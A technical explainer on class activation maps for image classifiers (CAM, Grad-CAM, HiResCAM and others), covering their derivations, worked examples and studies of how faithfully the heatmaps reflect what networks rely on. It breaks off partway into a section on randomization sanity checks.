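# Class activation maps: how reliable they are as explanations of what image classifiers rely on

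## What is a class activation map, and what is it taken to show?

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap laid over an image to mark the regions that led a classifier towards a particular answer. If the answer is "hen", the warm colours may cover the bird's head. The name also refers to the original method, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* for convolutional neural networks, then the dominant kind of image classifier. (The method is usually dated to the 2016 conference version.) Many variants followed, of which Grad-CAM is the most used. Researchers use the maps both to explain a classifier's answers and to locate objects that nobody has outlined by hand. It is harder to tell whether a map is good evidence of what the network relies on, which is a separate question from whether it finds the object.

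Class activation maps are very common. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such a method, and excludes the much larger number that only use one. In medical imaging the maps are close to a default. The 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a related method in 21 of 32 studies. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, also from 2026, covered 127 studies, of which only 47 offered any explanation of their classifier, and 31 of those 47 used Grad-CAM. These are counts of research papers, so we can infer little from them about how often doctors see the maps.

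### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network passes a grid of pixel values through a series of layers, each with a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. At every position in the grid, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and usually sets a negative result to zero (*Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the formula). The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its filters to these feature maps. By the last convolutional layer, the patterns are complex, perhaps a snout or a wheel, and the grid is coarse. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues built from a popular design called VGG, this layer produced 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells each.

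The network must then turn these grids into one score per class. Older designs fed every cell into further "fully connected" layers, which have many weights. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map with its average. The average reflects how strongly a pattern is present but not where. In that design, each class had its own feature map. Zhou and colleagues added a layer of weights after the pooling, so that every class score depends on every map. Each score is the weighted sum of the averages plus a bias, and a final softmax step converts the scores into probabilities.

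### The original map

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. The class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The class activation map uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging, so that it keeps a value for every cell:

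$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Since the order of two sums makes no difference, it follows that

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j).$$

The average of the map is therefore the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues sum the cells instead of averaging them, which changes the result only by a constant factor. They also set the bias to zero, so in their paper the map sums exactly to the class score.

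A small case makes this concrete. Suppose that a network has just two feature maps, of 2 by 2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their averages are 2 and 3. Let the weights for "cat" be 2 and −0.5, and let the bias be 0.5. The score for "cat" is then 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 3. The map is

$$M_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 2 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

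and its average is 10/4 = 2.5, which with the bias again gives 3. The top left cell put 12/4 = 3 points into the score, and the bottom right cell took one point out. Nothing here is an approximation.

The map breaks down the class's score, not its probability. The softmax computes each class's probability from the scores of all the classes, so a region can make "cat" more probable just by lowering the score for "dog", and the map for "cat" will be blank there. A later variant, Finer-CAM, maps the difference between the scores of two similar classes, which is often closer to what people want to know.

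### Grad-CAM

The derivation above works only for networks that end in pooling and a single layer of weights, and many did not. To apply it to AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers and retrain the networks on 1.3 million images, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting maps therefore explained the modified networks rather than the originals.

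Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose by a tiny amount. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all the cells of a feature map and uses the result as the weight of that map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right).$$

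ReLU sets negative values to zero. The method requires no new layers or retraining, and it works for any output that has a gradient, including a word in an image caption or the answer to a question about a picture. It also works at any convolutional layer, though most people use the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became progressively worse at locating objects at earlier layers.

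Where the original method applies, Grad-CAM produces the same map up to a constant factor. In a network with pooling, the gradient of the score is $w^c_k / Z$ in every cell of map $k$, so the average gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as the weight, is also $w^c_k / Z$. In the example above, the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.125, a quarter of the original ones, and the map before the ReLU has the values 3, 0.5, 0 and −1. These are also a quarter of the original values, and the difference disappears when the map is rescaled for display. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that several standard families (ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet) already end in the way the original method requires. In networks that end differently, the Grad-CAM map can fail to match how the network computes its score.

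Most other methods in the family keep the weighted sum but calculate the weights differently. Score-CAM, for example, uses each feature map as a mask on the image, runs the network on the masked image and takes the resulting score as the weight. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and weights it by how far the score falls.

### What happens before anyone sees the picture

The grid of numbers goes through three more operations before it becomes the familiar coloured overlay, and each of them discards or adds something.

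Software first sets the negative values to zero. In the example, the map becomes 12, 2, 0 and 0. The bottom left cell, which had no effect on the sum, now looks the same as the bottom right cell, which counted against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues defend this step, called a ReLU, on the ground that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the image. When they removed it, the rate at which Grad-CAM failed to locate the object in a standard benchmark rose from about 60% to 75%. This supports using the ReLU to locate objects, but explaining the score requires the negative values too, because they are as much a part of it as the positive ones.

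The next step divides every cell by the maximum, so the hottest cell becomes 1 whatever its original value. If every number in the two feature maps were half as large, the score would fall from 3 to 1.75 but the picture would not change. Red therefore marks the highest value in this image for this class, even if that value is small. This is easy to forget when maps for several classes are shown side by side. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building with maps for the network's five top guesses, in which the "dome" map highlights the round upper part and the "palace" map the flat lower part. With this scaling, a class to which the network gives almost no probability can have a spot as red as the top class's.

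Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, normally with interpolation, which smooths the transitions between neighbouring cells. The soft contours of the typical heatmap come from this step and carry no information about the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) notes that each cell of its 14 by 14 map stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can pick out a region of the hand but cannot separate one finger from the next. The map may be even less precise than this suggests, because a value in a deep layer generally depends on a much wider area of the image than the patch its cell covers.

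### What a reader may conclude

Zhou and colleagues describe their maps as showing "the discriminative image regions used by the CNN". Others go further. According to *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025), Grad-CAM allows clinicians to verify that a model focuses on meaningful anatomy. Several different claims are in play here, and they need different evidence:

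- The region contributed to the score.
- A change to the region would change the score.
- The network used the object, and not something next to it.
- The network reasons properly.

The arithmetic supports only the claim about contribution. In a network with pooling and one layer of weights, the cells of the unprocessed map add up to the class score.

A network relies on a region if a stated change to that region would change the network's class score. The change must be stated because different changes can give different answers. If the change is to set one cell of the last feature maps to zero and leave everything else alone, the cell's term is by construction the network's reliance on that cell. But people looking at a photograph are more likely to imagine covering part of it, which alters the pixels from which all the feature maps are computed. Suppose that, in the example, someone puts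 a grey square over the top left quarter. The 6 in the first feature map drops to 0, but the edge of the square happens to resemble the filter's pattern, so the 2 beside it rises to 5. The score falls from 3 to 1.5, a drop of 1.5 rather than the 3 that the cell's term would suggest.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammogram classifiers, defines reliance on a lesion in this interventional way, without using a heatmap. Reliance is the drop in the score when the lesion is filled in from the surrounding tissue, minus the average drop when up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in the same way. The subtraction matters because altering any part of an image may lower the score a little.

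Selvaraju and colleagues made an early check of how well the maps predict the effect of such changes. They masked patches of 2,510 images one at a time and compared the changes in score with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original CAM, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its predecessors, and their figures support that ranking. But a correlation of 0.25 is still weak evidence that a heatmap shows what a classifier relies on, although masking is itself an imperfect standard of comparison.

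*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language systems, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. A heatmap that covers the tumour is plausible whether or not the tumour affected the score. The most dangerous explanations are convincing but wrong, because they give nobody a reason to look further. Yet plausibility is often what people want from the maps. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, heatmaps and similar pictures were the most common way to explain a finished model. The review says the main motive for using them is to show influential regions and align them with the radiologist's reasoning, and so to promote confidence. It is good for a classifier to align with the radiologist, but requiring this of explanations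 is perverse because it would favour a map that hides the classifier's mistakes.

The same confusion affects the claim that the network used the object. Researchers commonly measure how well a heatmap matches an object by intersection over union. They keep the part of the heatmap above some threshold as a mask, then divide the area where the mask and the object's true outline overlap by the total area they cover. If the mask has 60 pixels, the object has 100, and 40 belong to both, the result is 40/120, or 0.33. The average over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual score in weakly supervised segmentation, where a network learns to outline objects from labels that only name them. A high mIoU shows that the masks fit the objects, but not that the network relied on the objects. Draelos and Carin give the example of a classifier that recognises trains by the tracks.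 A faithful map should highlight the tracks, so it would score badly against the train's outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) adds the reverse case, in which the map fits the object but the network relies on the context.

Brain scans show how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of tumour. It classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline in only 7% of those images. We cannot tell from the overlap alone whether the map was wrong or the network was relying on something else in the scan. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work had found that the tumour types in this dataset can be predicted from parts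 of the image outside the tumour.

Even a faithful map of a network that does rely on the object does not show that the network reasons properly, because a heatmap shows only which region mattered, and the network could be responding to different properties of that region. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in discussing a picture that their network labels "tiger cat". Grad-CAM finds the cat easily, but the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose that kind of cat, and they had to combine it with a finer-grained method to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. Similarly, a highlighted patch over a lung could come from a network that responds to the signs of pneumonia or from one that responds to the grain of the X-ray in that spot.

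## Does the heatmap match the network's own calculation?

In a network that ends in pooling and one layer of weights, the cells of the class activation map add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Something similar may hold in other networks, depending on the layers between the last feature maps and the score. Even an exact match only relates the cells of a coarse grid to a raw score, whereas people who look at a heatmap usually want to know how parts of the photograph affected the prediction.

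### Networks without pooling

Some networks skip the pooling and connect every cell of every feature map directly to the class scores. Each cell then has a weight of its own, $w^c_{k,ij}$, and the score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

The obvious way to break this down is to credit each cell with its own terms in the sum. Draelos and Carin proposed a method, HiResCAM, that does so. It multiplies the value in each cell by the gradient in the same cell, and then adds up the products over the feature maps:

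$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}.$$

The match is exact because the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, so its gradient with respect to each activation $A^k_{ij}$ is that activation's weight, $w^c_{k,ij}$. Replacing the gradients in $H_c(i,j)$ with these weights gives $\sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij}$, which is what the cell adds to the score. The whole map therefore sums to the score minus the bias.

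Grad-CAM starts from the same gradients as HiResCAM but averages them over each feature map before multiplying. For example, if a network has one feature map with two cells, both with the value 4, and the weights are 1 and 0 with no bias, the score is 4 and all of it comes from the left cell. HiResCAM gives (4, 0). Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 0.5 and gives (2, 2), so it marks both cells equally even though the right cell contributes nothing to the score.

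Grad-CAM can also get the sign of a cell's contribution wrong. If two cells each have an activation of 4 and their weights are 3 and −1, they contribute 12 and −4. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 1, and gives (4, 4), as if the right cell supported the class. With weights of 1 and −1, the average is zero, so the map is blank whatever the cells contain. Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM can only scale a feature map or reverse its sign as a whole. It cannot change the pattern within the map, even where the network's weights do.

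Pooling removes the difficulty because it gives all the cells of a feature map the same gradient. Averaging the gradients then changes nothing, so HiResCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM and the original CAM, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree in any network that pools its last feature maps immediately, even if several layers follow the pooling. However, the cells are guaranteed to add up to the score only if a single linear layer follows.

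*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on MobileNetV2, and attributed the agreement to the small size of the network's last feature maps, 7 by 7 cells. A likelier reason is that MobileNetV2, in its standard form, pools those maps before classifying, which makes the two methods produce the same heatmap. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, remark that Grad-CAM lacks HiResCAM's relation to the score. That is true in general, but not for the ResNet-50 they use in their main experiments, which ends in pooling and one linear layer.

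To measure the mismatch where it does occur, Draelos and Carin modified two standard networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, so that they ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. They trained them on 7,087 photographs and compared the heatmaps with the locations the networks had used on 1,449 others. The comparison was by L2 distance: take the difference in every cell, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. These are some of the results for Grad-CAM:

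| Class | DenseNet-121 variant | ResNet-34 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Train | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 1.19 | 1.31 |

HiResCAM's distance is 0 in every row of the original table by definition, because the "locations used" are the terms of the score, which are what HiResCAM computes. The table therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM. The distance has no natural scale, so it is hard to say whether 1.2 is a lot.

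Draelos and Carin show chest CT examples of two lung abnormalities where, for the same network and scan, HiResCAM highlights the lungs but Grad-CAM highlights the body wall and heart. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a sound network. Draelos and Carin chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are. In general, Grad-CAM tended to highlight larger, smoother areas, which helps when the aim is to outline objects.

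HiResCAM's guarantee is also narrow, covering only the last convolutional layer of a network with exactly one fully connected layer after it. With more layers, the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, and multiplying it by the activation may not give a share of the score. Suppose a hidden unit adds two cells and subtracts 3, and the score is the result, or 0 if the result is negative. If both cells are 2, the score is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell a value of 2. These values aren't shares of the score, because they add up to 4, and they aren't the effects of removing a cell, because setting either cell to 0 would lower the score by only 1.

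Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every convolutional network, and they advised people who need a guarantee to choose a network that fits the proof. Researchers often apply HiResCAM to networks that don't fit it. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of aerial wildlife monitoring, uses it on Faster R-CNN, an object detector in which many layers follow the one that supplies the feature maps. The map may still be useful there, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

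### A network with no access to the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use part of the image by cutting the connections from the lower part of the last feature maps. They therefore knew in advance that any heat in the unused part of the image would be an error.

They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling step that keeps the highest value in each small block of cells, and one linear layer. All weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, except that the weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any cell satisfies

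$$\mathbb{E}[L(i,j)] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert_2 .$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before max-pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size afterwards, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is the length of the vector of pixel values in the patch beneath the cell. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is entirely black, so Grad-CAM should on average show some heat wherever the image is not black, including in the half of the image that cannot affect the score.

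The theorem proves only that nothing in Grad-CAM suppresses activity in the disconnected region. The linear layer's random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value of the map is zero everywhere before the final ReLU. The ReLU makes the expected value positive by setting the negative half of the noise to zero. The theorem does not show how strong the activity is relative to the rest of the map, or what happens after training, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined these questions in an experiment.

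They took VGG16, removed its last max-pooling step to keep a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. The upper five rows still depend on most of the image, because each cell draws on a wide area. By tracing the connections back, they found that the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. They then trained the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It put the right class first for 66.5% of the validation images and among its top five for 87.0%, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network with those weights intact. The drop in accuracy is modest, probably because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

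Two new datasets of 100 images each place a second animal in the unseen strip, where a heatmap could wrongly highlight it. In STACK-MIX, the upper 170 rows come from one photograph of an animal and the lower 54 from another photograph of the same species. This leaves a visible seam, so STACK-GEN uses generated pictures of one animal stacked on another of its kind, cropped so that one animal is mostly inside the strip.

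The test covered most of the well-known variants of Grad-CAM. Besides Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which take their weights from masking the image and from removing feature maps, these were:

- XGrad-CAM takes an average of the gradients in which cells with high activations count for more.
- Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and adjusts them with second and third derivatives, with the aim of covering several objects of one class.
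- Opti-CAM searches for the combination of weights whose map, used as a mask, gives the highest score.
- Eigen-CAM ignores the classes and displays the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the pattern that accounts for most of their variation.

All of these give a whole feature map one weight. For each method, Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the L2 norm of the map inside the unseen strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map, and multiplied by 100:

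| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The score is a ratio of norms, so Grad-CAM's 22.7 does not mean that 22.7% of its heat is in the strip. Squaring the score gives the strip's share of the map's squared values, which is about 5% for Grad-CAM and 27% for Eigen-CAM. The strip covers 24% of the image, so a completely even map would score 49 (the square root of 0.24 is 0.49). Grad-CAM therefore puts much less heat in the strip than an even map would, and Eigen-CAM puts in slightly more. Eigen-CAM's result is unsurprising because the method does not use the layers in which the cut was made. Grad-CAM's score had a standard deviation of 13.4 across images, so some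 maps had almost no heat in the strip and others had much more than the average.

I would not conclude from these figures that Grad-CAM is mostly wrong, even on this network.

A reader cannot tell the misplaced heat from the rest. On an ordinary network, nobody knows which regions are disconnected, so a second animal faintly highlighted at the bottom of the picture looks like evidence that the network used it.

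HiResCAM scores 0 because the gradient in the disconnected cells is exactly zero. (The proof does not apply here, because VGG16 has three fully connected layers.) LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test, would also score 0, because it too multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's gradient, with negative gradients set to zero.

### How much of the image a cell depends on

HiResCAM's map was wrong in a different way in the same experiment. It was blank from the 89th row of pixels down, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the network's score. The 82 rows in between could change the score, but HiResCAM never highlights them.

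This happens because software stretches the 14 by 14 grid over the image as if each cell represented only the 16 by 16 pixels beneath it. The five connected rows of cells therefore appear to cover the top 80 rows of pixels, plus a few more from interpolation, but those cells depend on the top 170 rows.

A cell's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it, and it grows with every layer. A 3 by 3 filter adds one cell on each side. In the last block of VGG16, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so the block's three layers add 48 pixels on each side. With all the layers included, the receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. That is 150 times the area of the patch that the heatmap assigns to the cell. In deeper networks such as ResNet-50, the receptive field is larger than the whole image.

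In a network with global average pooling, the heatmap gives the exact contribution of each cell in the final feature map, but not of each part of the photograph. If the top left cell added 3 points to the score, some of those points may be due to pixels far from the top left of the photograph. Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually influence it more than those at the edge, because they reach it by more routes, and class activation maps find objects often enough to suggest that position is roughly preserved. But this is a tendency of trained networks, and the algebra doesn't guarantee it. The contributions would still add up to the score if the network's filters moved every pattern to the opposite corner.

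Neither kind of map in the experiment correctly showed which pixels could affect the network's output. Grad-CAM highlighted a strip that could not affect it, and HiResCAM left a band unhighlighted even though the network could use it. HiResCAM's error is arguably less of a problem, because its map is right about the cells and a reader who knows the receptive field can allow for the blur. However, published papers rarely give the receptive field with their heatmaps.

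### Different maps for identical predictions

The other gap is between the score and the prediction. A classifier with a softmax converts the scores into probabilities by

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_d e^{S_d}},$$

and adding the same number $\delta$ to every score multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^\delta$, which cancels. Only the differences between scores matter.

Now take a network with pooling and add the same vector $u$, with one entry $u_k$ per feature map, to the weights of every class. Writing $\bar{A}^k$ for the average of feature map $k$, the new score of class $c$ is

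$$S'_c = b_c + \sum_k (w^c_k + u_k)\bar{A}^k = S_c + \sum_k u_k \bar{A}^k.$$

The added term is the same for all classes, so every probability stays the same, for this image and for any other. The class activation map, however, becomes

$$M'_c(i,j) = M_c(i,j) + \sum_k u_k A^k_{ij},$$

and here the added term varies from cell to cell. We have two networks that no test of their predictions could tell apart, with different heatmaps.

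The two-map network from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. The weights for "cat" were 2 and −0.5, the score was 3, and the map had the values 12 and 2 in the top row and 0 and −4 in the bottom row. Let "dog" have weights of 1 and 0 and no bias, which gives it a score of 2. Adding 1 to the second weight of both classes raises the scores to 6 and 5. The difference is still 1, and the probability of "cat" is still 73%. But the map for "cat" is now

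$$M'_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 6 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right cell used to count against "cat" and was blank in the displayed picture. It now looks like evidence for "cat", at a third of the maximum heat.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, derive the shift for a single feature map and note that a large enough shift can reverse the sign of every weight. Setpal and Liu state the most general form of the result, that for a given image, adding the same grid of numbers to every class's HiResCAM map leaves the prediction unchanged, whatever the numbers are. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, treat this as a violation of a basic requirement that two networks which compute the same function should have the same explanation. Their example adds a constant to every cell, and they note that rescaling the map from its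 minimum to its maximum would undo that. Rescaling does not undo a change to the weights, because such a change adds an uneven pattern to the map.

This probably doesn't matter much for networks that people train in practice, as long as nobody has tampered with them. With the usual loss function, the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\bar{A}$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities $p_c$ and the labels $y_c$ each sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' weight vectors where it started, close to zero, and shrinking the weights during training, as is common, brings it closer still. Ordinary training should therefore not produce a large shared vector $u$. Consistent with this, *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) reports that on normally trained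 networks, a map of the class score minus the mean of the other scores matches Grad-CAM.

The freedom becomes a practical problem when training uses the maps. Some methods penalise a network for heat on the background, and a network could reduce the penalty by shifting all its maps together without changing how it uses the background. Setpal and Liu hypothesise that this is why several such methods do worse than ordinary training on ImageNet.

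Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's. Any pattern that is common to both drops out. In the example, "cat" minus "dog" is 6 and 0 in the top row and 0 and −4 in the bottom row, both before and after the shift. For a network without biases, Setpal and Liu prove that these difference maps also determine the probability:

$$p_c = \left( \sum_d \exp\left( -\sum_{i,j} \left[ H_c(i,j) - H_d(i,j) \right] \right) \right)^{-1}.$$

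They add that a patch has no influence on the prediction if it is zero in all the difference maps for a class. For the reasons given above, this is true of the cell but not necessarily of the image patch beneath it.

Comparing classes has a benefit even where no shift is present. A map for one breed of dog will highlight whatever dogs have in common, which explains why the classifier didn't answer "bus" but not why it chose that breed. Finer-CAM addresses the choice of breed by subtracting the score of a similar class. However, there is then no longer one map per prediction. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 differences to show for each answer, and according to Eshghi and colleagues the method works best when the chosen alternative is a close visual competitor. Averaging over the alternatives, as Setpal and Liu also do, produces a single map but gives the close competitor the same weight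 as unrelated classes such as "bus".

Oh and Noh instead attach a second set of output weights to the finished network and train each class in it as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same number to all the scores would change those answers, so the weights are no longer free to shift. They draw the heatmap from the new weights but still use the old ones for the prediction. They measure fidelity by how far the network's confidence falls when the heatmap is used to dim the rest of the image. This drop was often much smaller with the new weights. For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on photographs of cars, it shrank from 29.5% to 3.7%, but for the original CAM with VGG-16 on the same photographs, it grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. More fundamentally, the heatmap now explains weights that did not make the prediction, and the two sets need not rely on the same evidence.

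Kim and colleagues respond by changing the classifier. Their network, CALM, treats the location of the decisive cue as an unknown to be inferred. For every cell, one branch computes the probability of each class if the cue is in that cell, and another computes the probability that the cue is there. Multiplying the two gives a joint probability for each class and cell, and summing over the cells gives the prediction. Suppose there are two cells, and the cue is in the left one with probability 0.7 and in the right one with probability 0.3. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 when the cue is in the left cell and 0.2 when it is in the right, the map for "cat" is 0.63 and 0.06, and the network's probability for "cat" is their sum, 0.69.

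Here the cells add up to the probability, not just the score. Adding the same number to every class in a cell has no effect, because the softmax is applied within each cell before the cells are summed. No one labels where the cues are, so the network has to learn their locations too. The more successful version of the training uses expectation-maximization, in which the network's current estimate of the cue's location repeatedly serves as a target for the next update.

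Kim and colleagues tested the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, checking whether the difference between the two species' maps picked out those parts. CALM's mean precision was 34.3%, against 29.6% for CAM, but it was 27.3% with the simpler training method. The test partly measures plausibility, because the network may not tell the species apart by the parts that a bird guide would mention. With CALM, classification accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet and from 72.1% to 70.1% on a set of everyday objects, though it rose slightly on the birds.

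CALM thus offers a cleaner definition than CAM, but it requires training a different network, so it cannot explain an existing one. Its cells also have receptive fields, so "the cue was here" still refers to a position in the grid.

### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in the usual sense. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The standard design adds a class token that doesn't represent any patch, and the final linear layer computes the class scores from this token alone.

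To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, people discard the class token, arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a feature map. The earlier algebra does not apply here, because the score is not a sum over the patch tokens. At the end of the network, the patch tokens have no effect on the score. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that maps from the final layer can be almost blank for this reason.

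One can take the tokens from an earlier point, but there are many to choose from. Wall and colleagues list six places within each layer and two ways of averaging the gradients. For a standard transformer with twelve layers, this gives 144 different "Grad-CAM" maps of the same prediction. They drew these maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like an inverted map of the dog. Middle layers often gave more convincing pictures than the last one. That is a reason to use them, but it is equally a concern, because an author can pick the map that looks best.

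Published papers seldom give enough detail to rule this out. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. They found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software package, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their adaptation or named earlier work that had made one. The papers came from a limited set of venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

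*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes its method more explicitly than most papers, in enough detail for a reader to reproduce it. It applies both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a transformer called DINOv2, at the start of the final layer, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token through attention. It removes the class token, arranges the other 256 tokens in a 16-by-16 grid, and compares the maps with doctors' outlines of retinal lesions. But an attention step and further processing separate these tokens from the score, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply, and using HiResCAM is no reason to trust the maps more.

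Other methods were designed specifically for transformers. Eshghi and colleagues describe one by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that starts at the output and passes "relevance" back through the layers, through both the attention and the connections that bypass it. The method aims to keep total relevance constant. It resembles an exact breakdown of the output more than Grad-CAM adapted to transformers does, but it still depends on rules for dividing relevance at each step, and different rules give different maps.

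The original derivation does work for one kind of transformer, which has no class token and instead averages the patch tokens before a single linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that class activation mapping extends directly to these networks, and the tokens' contributions then add up to the score just as the cells' do in a convolutional network. The paper also argues that the tokens keep their correspondence to regions of the image, which Setpal and Liu dispute because attention mixes the tokens. Both can be partly right. The sum over tokens is exact, but with unrestricted attention every token can depend on the entire image after a single layer. How far a token still represents its own patch therefore has to be measured for each network. The correspondence may well hold better in the paper's example, a Swin transformer, because that design confines attention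 to small windows.

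## Does the heatmap change when the network changes?

Exact breakdowns of the class score exist only for certain networks, but we can check any network's heatmaps more crudely by damaging the network and comparing the heatmaps from before and after. If the network has lost everything it learned and the heatmap still covers the bird in a photo, the heatmap cannot have depended on what the network learned.

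Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They had noticed that some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, but its output can easily pass for an explanation because it traces the outline of the bird.

### The two randomization tests

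The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues began with the final layer, which computes the class scores, and worked back towards the input, recomputing the heatmap at each stage. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

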